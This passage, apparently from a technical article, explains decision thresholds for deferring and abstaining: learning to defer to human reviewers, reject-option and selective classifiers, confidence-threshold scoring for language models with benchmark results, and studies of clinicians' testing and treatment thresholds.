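The proof is the same as for Chow's rule, but the reviewer's expected loss can differ from case to case. Madras and colleagues prove that the rule reduces to Chow's when this loss is constant. If the reviewer has the same sensitivity and specificity for every patient, the rule reduces to the testing thresholds.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that when every error carries a loss of 1 and asking the reviewer carries none, the model should defer if the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's most likely label. They also allow asking to carry a loss. If that loss is 0.05 and the model gives an 85 percent probability that a mark is a Q, it should pass the mark to the clerk only if she has a better than 90 percent chance of reading it correctly.

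Before deferring, the model has to estimate how likely the reviewer is to be right, using only the information the model has. This is difficult if the reviewer's advantage comes from information that the model lacks, such as notes withheld for privacy. Mozannar and Sontag describe identifying such cases as the hard task.

### When the reviewer finds the same cases hard

If a clerk has time to review only 100 marks, Chow's rule sends her the 100 that the machine is most likely to misread. This can be worse than sending her none. Suppose the machine misreads 30 percent of smudged marks and 20 percent of marks in an ornate typeface, while the clerk misreads 40 percent of the smudged marks and 2 percent of the ornate ones. Chow's rule would send her 100 smudged marks, raising the expected number of errors among them from 30 to 40, whereas sending her 100 ornate marks would lower the number among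 those from 20 to 2.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model may be very inaccurate on tumours without pigment and so pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on these tumours, the model should make the decision despite its uncertainty.

They tested this with simulated reviewers on two datasets, one for predicting whether defendants would reoffend and one for predicting patients' health. For the first, the reviewer was a second model that was also given whether the defendant had reoffended violently. It was wrong 24 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the ordinary model. They then made the reviewer unreliable for younger defendants by reversing each of its predictions for them with 30 percent probability, which left it less accurate overall than the ordinary model.

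At every deferral rate, the model trained with the reviewer's decisions gave more accurate results than one trained with a fixed cost of rejection. It deferred more often on the older defendants, for whom the reviewer was reliable. The best combinations also outperformed both the ordinary model and the reviewer alone, so a reviewer with a higher average error rate than the model can still be worth consulting.

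### Training the model around the reviewer

Knowing where a reviewer is weak can also change what the classifier should learn. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the cases form two groups, and the reviewer labels the larger group perfectly. A linear classifier trained on all the cases fits neither group well. It would do better to learn only the smaller group and defer on the rest. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, training the classifier and the deferral rule together raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over training separate models of the label and the reviewer and comparing their confidence to decide when to defer.

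Their method treats deferral as an extra label. Training rewards the network for choosing the correct label, and also for deferring on any case the reviewer judged correctly. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each ordinary label's score becomes proportional to its probability, and the score for deferring becomes proportional to the reviewer's chance of being right. The best rule is then to choose the option with the highest score. The method needs a record of the reviewer's decisions on cases whose correct labels are known.

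Mozannar and Sontag also tried it on small photographs, simulating the reviewer from the labels 50 people had given each one. This reviewer was right 95.2 percent of the time overall, but 97.8 percent for horses and only 91.0 percent for cats. The joint method labelled about half of the photographs itself, and the combined accuracy was 96.3 percent. A method that compared separately trained confidence estimates deferred far fewer photographs, but its combined accuracy was 95.1 percent, no better than the reviewer's own.

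High accuracy can hide an uneven distribution of errors. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag paired a classifier for hateful or offensive tweets with a simulated reviewer. The classifier's false alarm rate differed by 0.23 between tweets in African-American English and other tweets, while the reviewer's differed by only 0.03. Combining the two by comparing confidence estimates raised the difference to 0.45. Adding a fair reviewer therefore doesn't necessarily make such a system fairer.

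With several reviewers, the same rule applies to each, and the case goes to whoever has the lowest expected loss, including the cost of asking. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later training methods for this situation and points out that many of them are not guaranteed to find a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, even when such a pair exists among those permitted.

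### Do radiologists and AI make the same mistakes?

The overlap between the cases that reviewers find difficult and those that are difficult for a model differs between tasks and has to be measured. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports a Dutch study of 41,469 breast-screening exams. The researchers used half of the exams to set thresholds and the other half to test them. The AI's decision was used alone when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read each of the remaining exams.

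The AI was certain about 38 percent of the exams. The combined strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 when radiologists read everything. The AI was better at ranking exams with cancer above those without when it was certain (0.96) than when it was not (0.87), on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The uncertainty measure was highest when the AI's score for the most suspicious region was near one half. The strategy was therefore close to Chow's rule, since it took no account of how well radiologists would read a particular exam. But Verboom, who led the study, told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams about which the AI was uncertain. Their average error rate across all exams therefore understates their error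 rate on the exams they would receive. Deferral may still be the right choice, because two radiologists may read a difficult exam better than the AI does.

The errors overlapped much less in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of bleeding inside the skull on brain scans. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds and the AI missed 45, but no bleed was missed by both. The paper calls this complete complementarity. Its sensitivity figures imply about 1,100 bleeds, so we would expect both to miss only about half a bleed even if their errors were unrelated. The result is evidence against a strong overlap, but it does not show that either is especially good at detecting the bleeds the other tends to miss. The radiologists also had AI assistance, which may have affected which bleeds they missed.

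### How deferral changes the reviewer's decisions

The Dutch study combined the AI's output with readings radiologists had made in ordinary screening. This assumes they would have read the exams the same way if they had been told the AI was uncertain. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states.

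Each clinician considered nine written cases, drawn from 45 real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any number of these conditions. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to see only some of them. The second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message implied nothing about the diagnosis.

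The results below cover only the predictions that the researchers had selected for withholding, nearly nine-tenths of which were wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Needless treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The last column shows, for example, that clinicians working without AI gave treatment for 40 percent of the conditions that patients did not have.

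Withholding the predictions brought needless treatments back to their original level, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the AI's mistakes. The rise in missed treatments from 31 to 42 percent was statistically significant, though the fall in overall accuracy from 62 to 55 percent was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, or that the conditions still displayed came to mind more easily.

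How much deferral helped depends on how harmful each type of error is. Deferral recovered 5 of the 12 percentage points of accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. But suppose a missed treatment is nine times as bad as a needless one, as for the sore throat, and half of the conditions need treatment. The average loss per decision is then 1.60 units without AI, 2.12 with the predictions shown and 2.10 with them withheld, so deferral removes almost none of the added loss.

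The change in clinicians' behaviour also affects when a model should defer. Without AI, their sensitivity on these decisions was 0.69 and their specificity 0.60. Using those figures and the costs from the sore throat example, an engineer would set the middle zone at 6.8 to 16 percent. After the model deferred, clinicians' sensitivity was 0.58 and their specificity 0.59, which narrows the zone to 8.2 to 12 percent. The engineer therefore needs to measure reviewers' errors on the cases they receive, after they learn that the model has deferred, and at a realistic workload.

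The study is a limited guide to hospital practice. The clinicians knew the cases were part of a survey. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and a working system would not have those diagnoses.

Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the problem. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one before, the rate of missed treatments after deferral was 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the other 181. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, because the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. They suggest that formal training could help by making clear that clinicians should still consider every condition on which the model defers.

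## Abstention in trained classifiers and language models

Chow proved his rule for a machine that has the true posterior probability of every label. A trained classifier has only estimates based on a limited number of examples. Small errors in these estimates often leave its decisions unchanged, but larger ones can make it reject the wrong cases.

### Separate thresholds for each class

In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto proposed setting a separate threshold for each class, and reported better results on images of the ground from several remote sensors.

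Suppose a machine scans 200 marks. It labels 100 of them Q, each with a stated probability of 90 percent, but only 75 of these labels are right. It labels the other 100 O, each with a stated probability of 80 percent, and 95 are right. Any single threshold on the stated probability that accepts the Os also accepts the less reliable Qs.

| Minimum stated probability | Rejected | Errors |
|---|---|---|
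| 75% for both letters | 0 | 30 |
| 85% for both letters | 100 | 25 |
| 95% for Q, 75% for O | 100 | 5 |

With a separate threshold for each class, the machine makes a fifth as many errors for the same number of rejections. This works here because the machine is equally overconfident about all the Qs. If it were overconfident about Qs in one typeface and underconfident about Qs in another, a single threshold for the class could not correct both.

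### Training with a rejection loss

Another approach includes the penalty for rejecting in the training, so that the classifier needs no probabilities. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) did this for two classes in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*. Their classifier gives each mark a score. A clearly positive score means Q, a clearly negative one means O, and a score near zero means reject.

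The loss that matters is 1 for an error, *d* for a rejection and 0 for a correct label. It is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between these values, so a small change in a score usually has no effect on it. Bartlett and Wegkamp replaced it with a loss made of straight lines. Let *z* be the score if the mark is really a Q, and the score with its sign reversed if it is really an O. The new loss is

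1 − *z* × (1 − *d*)/*d* if *z* is below 0

1 − *z* if *z* is between 0 and 1

0 if *z* is above 1

If *d* = 0.2, the loss rises four times as steeply for scores on the wrong side of zero as for scores on the right side. If *d* = 0.5, the two slopes are equal, and the formula is the usual training loss for a support vector machine. This is a common type of classifier that always gives a label.

Minimising the new loss reproduces Chow's rule. Consider a mark with a probability *p* of being a Q. Raising its score from −1 to 0 changes the expected loss by 1 − *p*/*d*, and raising it from 0 to 1 changes the expected loss by (1 − *d* − *p*)/*d*. If *p* is below *d*, both steps increase the loss, so the best score is −1. If *p* is above 1 − *d*, both steps reduce it, so the best score is 1. If *p* is between *d* and 1 − *d*, the expected loss falls until the score reaches 0 and then rises, so the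 best score is 0 and the classifier should reject. For example, when *d* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.6, the expected loss is 3 at a score of −1, 1 at 0 and 2 at 1.

With limited data the scores will not be exactly −1, 0 or 1, so the designer needs a cut-off for abstaining. Bartlett and Wegkamp show that abstaining when the score is between −½ and ½ gives the tightest guarantee on expected cost. The classifier's expected cost then exceeds that of Chow's rule by at most 2*d* times the amount by which its training loss exceeds the minimum. Their method also learns faster when few cases have probabilities close to *d* or 1 − *d*.

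The designer has to know *d* before training starts, and has to train the classifier again if the cost changes.

### Fixing the error rate or the coverage

Owners who cannot quantify the loss from rejecting a case can instead limit the error rate among accepted cases, or set a minimum for coverage, the share of cases that the classifier labels. This is called selective classification. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied its strictest form, in which the classifier must make no errors on the cases it accepts and should accept as many as it can. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed how to use a sample of labelled cases to set a threshold on a trained classifier's uncertainty, so that the error rate among accepted cases would very probably stay below a target.

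Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the same kind of rule is best whether the owner fixes the penalty for rejecting, the error rate or the coverage. The classifier chooses the label with the lowest expected loss, accepts it if that loss is below a cut-off and rejects the case if it is above. Only cases exactly at the cut-off may need a random choice between accepting and rejecting, as in Chow's example with uniform distributions. The rule is best for the same reason as Chow's rule, which makes the fewest errors at any given rejection rate.

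In the earlier example with two normal distributions, the machine can reject every mark with more than a 30 percent chance of error. This rule is best for an owner who considers a rejection 0.3 times as bad as an error. It is also best for an owner who allows a 9.7 percent error rate among accepted marks, and for one whose clerks can check about a fifth of all marks.

A limit on the average error rate is less strict than the same limit applied to each case. An owner who allows errors on 10 percent of accepted marks might reject every mark with more than a 10 percent chance of error. The machine would then reject 52 percent of marks, rather than the roughly 20 percent needed to meet her limit, and its error rate would be 3.7 percent, far below that limit. *Error rate control for classification rules in multiclass mixture models* (2021) similarly finds that accepting only cases with a probability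 of at least 95 percent is stricter than a 5 percent limit on the average error rate requires.

### When a classifier needs calibrated probabilities

An owner who fixes the coverage, the share of cases to accept, needs only a correct ranking of cases from most to least certain. She can accept cases from the top of the ranking until she reaches that share. Franc and colleagues call any score that ranks cases correctly a proper uncertainty score, and it need not be a probability.

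An owner who fixes the cost of rejecting also needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose a machine is overconfident and reports the square of the true odds. With a rejection cost of 0.2, it should accept only marks that it has at least an 80 percent chance of reading correctly. But it reports 80 percent (odds of 4) when the true probability is 67 percent (odds of 2), so it also accepts every mark between 67 and 80 percent, as if rejecting cost 0.33. Squaring the odds does not change their order, so if the owner fixed the coverage instead, the machine would accept the same marks as a calibrated one.

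The owner can correct the probabilities by checking, on labelled marks, how often the machine is right at each level of stated confidence. An owner who fixes the error rate also needs labelled marks, to find out how many of the top-ranked marks the machine can accept without exceeding that rate. Either adjustment may fail if the marks later change. If printing quality declines, a machine with fixed coverage must still accept the same share of marks, even though more of them are hard to read.

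Franc and colleagues also give two ways to learn a ranking for an existing classifier. One trains a second function to predict the classifier's loss on each case. The other counts, for each case the classifier got wrong, how many cases have an equal or higher uncertainty score, and minimises the total. This moves the errors towards the uncertain end of the ranking. In their experiments, the second method consistently gave better rankings than the common measures of uncertainty.

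### A scoring rule for language models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can abstain by answering "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers' tests discourage abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. On such a benchmark, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. In Chow's terms, a rejection carries the same penalty as an error, so the model should never reject.

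Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If *p* is the probability that the model's best answer is right, answering has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so answering is better than abstaining only when *p* is above *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 at 75 percent and 9 at 90 percent. (The paper prints 2 for 75 percent, which is a slip.)

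This is Chow's rule with scores in place of costs. A correct reading costs −1, a rejection 0 and an error *t*/(1 − *t*). Substituting these into his formula gives

rejection threshold = [0 − (−1)] / [*t*/(1 − *t*) − (−1)] = 1 − *t*

Chow's machine rejects a case when its highest probability is below *t*, which is 1 minus Chow's rejection threshold. The total score also has the same form as Vickers and Elkin's net benefit, with right answers in place of true positives and wrong answers in place of false positives. The penalty for each wrong answer or false positive is the odds at the threshold probability, which here is *t*.

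Other papers use different points for the same rule. At a threshold of 75 percent, Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for a wrong answer. Their later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses 1, 0.75 and 0, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 0.25, 0 and −0.75. The best decision is the same under all three, because each set can be converted into the others by multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant, or both.

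The rule is harder to apply to a language model than to a character reader. The reader has a short list of labels, but a model can phrase a correct answer in a huge number of ways, so the probability of one wording is not the probability that the answer is right. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest checking how a model's right and wrong answers change with the threshold, which does not require the model to output a probability. They accept that the thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating the weight limit of a lift, so the right penalty for an error depends on the use, and users rarely specify a threshold.

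### How often current models abstain

OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. The older model is slightly better on accuracy alone. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the newer model scores higher once the test deducts more than about 0.04 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 4 percent.

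Neither model was given a threshold. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without telling them the scoring rule. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores when a wrong answer loses 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50 percent.

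| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each model without the safeguard had a negative average score, so it would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

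When the questions did not mention the scoring rule, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score with a 1-point penalty from 0.05 to 0.28 but lowered its accuracy from 49 to 42 percent. A developer who wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would therefore leave it out. This supports the argument about incentives, but it does not show how much of the guessing in existing models results from those incentives.

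A more accurate model does not necessarily abstain more often. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57 percent of questions correctly on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test, the highest accuracy yet. On the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining nearly nine times in ten. If both figures are correct, it abstained on only about 5 percent of all questions.

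### Whether models follow the stated threshold

A model may abstain more often without comparing its confidence with the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) lists three requirements for following the threshold rule: the model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of the probability that its answer is right, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75 percent, they abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Some versions declined questions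 at a low threshold and answered them at a higher one, which a model following the threshold would not do unless its confidence in its answers changed.

The models could have failed because they estimated their own accuracy poorly. To rule this out, Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Even a model that changed its decisions gradually around the right thresholds could score about 0.22.

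These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the four models in the previous table, which did respond to the threshold. Larger models can still deviate widely from the threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran and colleagues asked models 1,000 questions with four possible answers and told them to abstain below a given level of confidence. Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of the questions at a threshold of 10 percent. It should have answered them all, because the most probable of four options always has a probability of at least 25 percent.

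With the same prompt, Google's Gemma 3 27B had the opposite problem and abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80 percent of questions at a threshold of 100 percent. For the main experiment, they used the wording that produced the most abstention at that threshold, so Gemma's results show what it can do with a favourable prompt.

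Models may also express doubt without acting on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang and colleagues compared models' decisions with the confidence they stated. The models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose, and their average scores became negative on GPQA and HLE, two sets of very difficult questions. According to Moon, scores improved when the researchers afterwards applied the abstention threshold to the stated confidence.

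### Applying the threshold outside the model

This last result suggests having a separate program make the comparison, which Moon tried with the small models. Each model answered every question and then, in a new conversation, judged whether its answer was correct. The program took the probability the model assigned to "correct", recalibrated it using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the recalibrated probability was above the threshold, so raising the threshold could never increase the number of answers released.

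After recalibration on questions from the same test, the method clearly scored higher than the "I abstain" instruction at a 50 percent threshold, but its advantage at 75 percent was uncertain. When Moon recalibrated it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to another set, PopQA, it scored lower than the instruction at 75 percent. An engineer who uses a fixed threshold therefore needs labelled questions like those the system will receive, as with any other classifier.

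Training a model to follow a threshold has not yet made it do so reliably. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with two thresholds, but the model did not respond consistently to other thresholds, and adding one line to the prompt stopped it from abstaining. A version trained with four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it failed the test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions too often differed from the rule it was trained on.

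## The thresholds clinicians use in practice

Researchers have to measure a clinician's threshold, whereas an engineer can look up a machine's. They have asked clinicians for it, calculated it from clinicians' estimates of harm and benefit, inferred it from their choices, and had groups agree on it. These methods can give very different results. In one group of Rwandan clinicians, the treatment threshold for tuberculosis was 53 percent when researchers asked for it and 3 percent when they calculated it.

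### Asking clinicians and calculating from their estimates

The simplest method is to ask clinicians for the lowest probability of disease at which they would treat. De Rooij and colleagues review two studies that did this for pulmonary tuberculosis in patients whose sputum showed no bacteria under the microscope. The 28 clinicians in Rwanda gave a threshold of 52.5 percent, and the 242 in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh gave 25 percent.

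Both studies also asked the clinicians to estimate the harms of untreated tuberculosis and of the drugs, and calculated a threshold from the answers.

| Source of the threshold | Rwanda | South Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' direct answers | 52.5% | 25.0% |
| Clinicians' estimates of illness and death | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| The same, plus cost and regret | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| Published estimates of illness and death | 2.7% | 5.9% |

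A threshold of 52.5 percent implies that a needless course of treatment is slightly worse than a missed case, but the same clinicians' estimates of illness and death imply that a missed case is about 35 times as bad as a needless course.

De Rooij and colleagues argue that clinicians know roughly how harmful the disease and the drugs are, because the clinicians' estimates and the published ones lead to similar thresholds. If so, the gap arises when clinicians combine the estimates into a threshold. The Rwandan figures fit this explanation well. In South Asia the published estimates give a threshold twice as high as the clinicians' estimates do, but both thresholds are far below 25 percent.

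A clinician's stated threshold is hard to interpret because it depends on how the clinician uses probabilities. Suppose a physician always overestimates the odds of disease threefold. If she treats at a stated probability of 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3), the true odds are 1 to 9, so she acts like a well-calibrated colleague with a threshold of 10 percent. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) reviews evidence that physicians are uncomfortable putting numbers on risk, often get them wrong, and state thresholds that don't match the ones they act on.

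A calculated threshold depends instead on which harms the researchers include. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that the low thresholds leave out the burden of overtreatment on clinics with few resources. They also point out that a patient with a 5 percent chance of tuberculosis may well have symptoms that better fit another disease, and that the clinician should treat that disease first.

The omitted harms would have to be large to explain the whole gap. Suppose they add the same loss for everyone who takes the drugs. To raise the calculated threshold from 2.9 to 25 percent in South Asia, that loss would have to be about 8 times the illness and death that a needless course causes. In Rwanda, the multiple would be about 18.

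### Inferring a threshold from choices

Researchers can give clinicians short written descriptions of patients, called vignettes, and ask what they would do, rather than ask them for a threshold. In early versions, clinicians also estimated each patient's probability of disease, which made it difficult to compare clinicians. In many later versions, researchers set the probability or calculate it from a published risk score.

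They then fit a curve to the choices by logistic regression. If *x* is the probability of disease and *P* is the probability that a clinician orders a test, the curve is

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *a* + *b* × *x*

The testing threshold is the value of *x* at which half the clinicians would order the test. At that value, *P* is 0.5 and the left side is zero, so the threshold is −*a*/*b*. For example, if *a* is −2 and *b* is 20, the threshold is 10 percent. The curve then predicts that 27 percent of clinicians would test a patient with a 5 percent chance of disease, and 88 percent would test one with a 20 percent chance.

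A gradual curve like this has two possible causes. Each clinician may have a sharp threshold that differs from her colleagues', or all of them may have the same threshold and apply it unreliably. The value of −*a*/*b* could be the same in both cases.

Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, used this method with 200 American and Swiss clinicians. For each case, the clinicians could rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. Three later studies adapted the method:

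- Ebell, Locatelli and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnosis and treatment of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with acute cough*, collected 764 decisions from 256 physicians in the two countries.
- Cai, Ebell and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, collected 570 decisions from 202 American clinicians. They could recommend rest at home, ask the patient to come in, or start treatment over the phone.
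- Cai, Ebell and Russo (2022), in *A Quantitative Study of the Decision Threshold*, asked 117 American clinicians whether they would test seven patients with sore throats for infectious mononucleosis, or glandular fever.

The table gives the results. The papers use "treatment threshold" for the upper bound, which is the test-treatment threshold in Pauker and Kassirer's terms.

| Condition | Clinicians | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
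|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza (2015) | US | 4.5% | 55% |
| Influenza (2015) | Swiss | 32% | 68% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (2015) | US | 3.8% | 76% |
| Acute coronary syndrome (2015) | Swiss | 0.7% | 58% |
| Pneumonia (2018) | US and Swiss | 9.5% | 43% |
| Influenza by telehealth (2022) | US | 24% | 63% |
| Mononucleosis (2022) | US | 9.5% | None |

The 2015 study found statistically significant differences between the countries only in the testing threshold for influenza and the test-treatment threshold for acute coronary syndrome. The other differences could be due to chance, including the one in the test-treatment threshold for pneumonia, which was 48 percent in the US and 64 percent in Switzerland. Vignettes about blood clots and urinary infections gave no clear results, perhaps because they were poorly worded. The journal has attached a correction to the paper. Cai and colleagues repeat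 the study's American influenza thresholds in their text, rounded to 5 and 55 percent.

If a test's accuracy is known, the two bounds determine B/H and the burden of testing. Cai and colleagues put the sensitivity of a rapid home influenza test at 70 percent and its specificity at 95 percent. If the test in the 2015 vignettes was equally accurate, the Americans acted as if a missed case were 2.4 times as bad as needless treatment and testing were 0.03 times as bad. The Swiss acted as if these ratios were 0.8 and 0.14, so they were less concerned about missing influenza and more reluctant to test for it. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn suggest that differences between the two healthcare systems may be responsible.

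The American testing threshold for influenza was about five times as high in the telehealth study as in 2015. One reason may be that gathering more evidence meant bringing the patient to the office, which is a greater burden than swabbing a patient who is already there. That burden alone would also have lowered the treatment threshold, but it was 63 percent in the telehealth study, compared with 55 percent in 2015, perhaps because clinicians were reluctant to prescribe by phone. The telehealth thresholds also rest on the clinicians' own estimates of probability, which were usually too high.

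The mononucleosis result doesn't fit the simplest version of the model. No drug treats the infection, so if B covers only the benefit of treatment, it is zero and no test is worth doing. Yet almost all the clinicians ordered the test when the probability was 25 to 30 percent. They must have seen some other benefit, such as avoiding antibiotics, which don't work against the virus. Cai, Ebell and Russo told the clinicians the probability in each case and acknowledge that this may have influenced their decisions. The probabilities were all between 1 and 30 percent, and a different range might have led to a different threshold.

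Boland and Lehmann estimated a separate treatment threshold for each of 58 glaucoma specialists. They showed the specialists 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure and asked how likely they would be to recommend treatment, on a seven-point scale from "Definitely No" to "Definitely Yes". The specialists saw each patient's risk factors but not the calculated five-year risk of glaucoma. A specialist's threshold was the risk at which their model predicted that she was equally likely to recommend treatment or advise against it.

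The analysis excluded two specialists because they treated everyone above a certain eye pressure. The other 56 had an average threshold of 23 percent, but the most common values were between 10 and 20 percent. Three physicians who never recommended treatment raised the average, because the researchers assigned them a threshold halfway between the highest risk in the cases and 100 percent. Experts had suggested treating at a risk of 15 percent, and a decision analysis had suggested 10 percent. The typical specialist's threshold was therefore much closer to the calculated one than the thresholds of clinicians in the tuberculosis studies were.

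### How accurately clinicians estimate probability

Clinicians can have reasonable thresholds and still make poor decisions if they misjudge the probability of disease. A physician who overestimates the odds threefold will put a patient's chance of streptococcal infection at 14 percent when it is really 5 percent. If her stated treatment threshold for sore throats is 10 percent, she will prescribe the antibiotic. With B = 9 and H = 1, treating this patient loses 0.5 units on average.

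In the cough study by Ebell and colleagues, 75 percent of physicians estimated a higher probability of pneumonia than a statistical model did. After the researchers gave them the model's estimate, physicians moved towards doing less in about 17 percent of decisions, either from treating to testing or from testing to ruling pneumonia out. They moved towards doing more in only 3.5 percent.

The testing threshold rose from 9.5 to 12.7 percent and the test-treatment threshold from 43 to 51 percent. Overestimation would produce this pattern if both sets of thresholds refer to the model's probabilities. Physicians who overestimate the probability of pneumonia will start treatment at a lower true probability than they will after learning the true figure.

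Estimates for influenza were also generally too high. Cai and colleagues compared them with a risk score based on four symptoms and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 25 percent of the score's figure. By this standard, 56 percent of the estimates were too high, 23 percent were correct and 21 percent were too low. Most of the underestimates were for patients with a high probability of influenza.

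Some of this error may be in the score. It gives a patient with a cough and no other listed symptom a 3 percent chance of influenza whether 10 or 30 percent of similar illnesses in the community are influenza. For a patient with a cough and chills, the same change raises the chance from 5 to 15 percent. When the community figure was 10 percent, 1 of 23 clinicians wanted to see or treat the patient with only a cough, but when it was 30 percent, 15 of 37 did. Their response seems more sensible than keeping her chance at 3 percent in both cases.

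After their first decision, the clinicians learned both the score's probability and the result of a home test, and they changed 52 percent of their decisions. The share of patients asked to come in fell from 41 to 20 percent. Because the clinicians learned both at once, it is unclear how many changes corrected a misjudged probability and how many responded to the test. The thresholds changed little. The lower one rose from 24 to 26 percent, and the upper one fell from 63 to 59 percent.

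### How a patient's condition changes the threshold

In *Determining clinical decision thresholds for HIV-positive patients suspected of having tuberculosis*, Boyles, Locatelli and colleagues (2017) varied the severity of illness as well as the probability of disease. Their survey had six scenarios and received 165 replies. It gave six thresholds, including the two inpatient treatment thresholds used earlier for Xpert, the rapid genetic test.

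| Suspected disease | Stable patient | Unstable patient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis in an inpatient, outside the brain | 79.6% | 3.4% |
| Pulmonary tuberculosis in an outpatient | 74.5% | 29.1% |
| Tuberculous meningitis | 51.4% | 0% |

For inpatients, these thresholds imply that a missed case is 28 times as bad as needless treatment if the patient is unstable, but only about a quarter as bad if the patient is stable. The second ratio is plausible because a clinician can send a stable patient home and start treatment later if the symptoms persist, so B is only the benefit of starting today rather than later.

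The threshold of 0 percent for unstable patients with possible meningitis can't be literally right unless the drugs do no harm. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (Boyles, Lynen and Seddon, 2020) interprets it as close to zero. It reports that almost all patients die without treatment and that about 60 percent of those with HIV die even with it, so treatment would prevent about 40 deaths per 100 cases in patients with HIV. Counting only deaths, a threshold of 1 percent would be right if treatment killed about 4 in every 1,000 patients who didn't have the disease.

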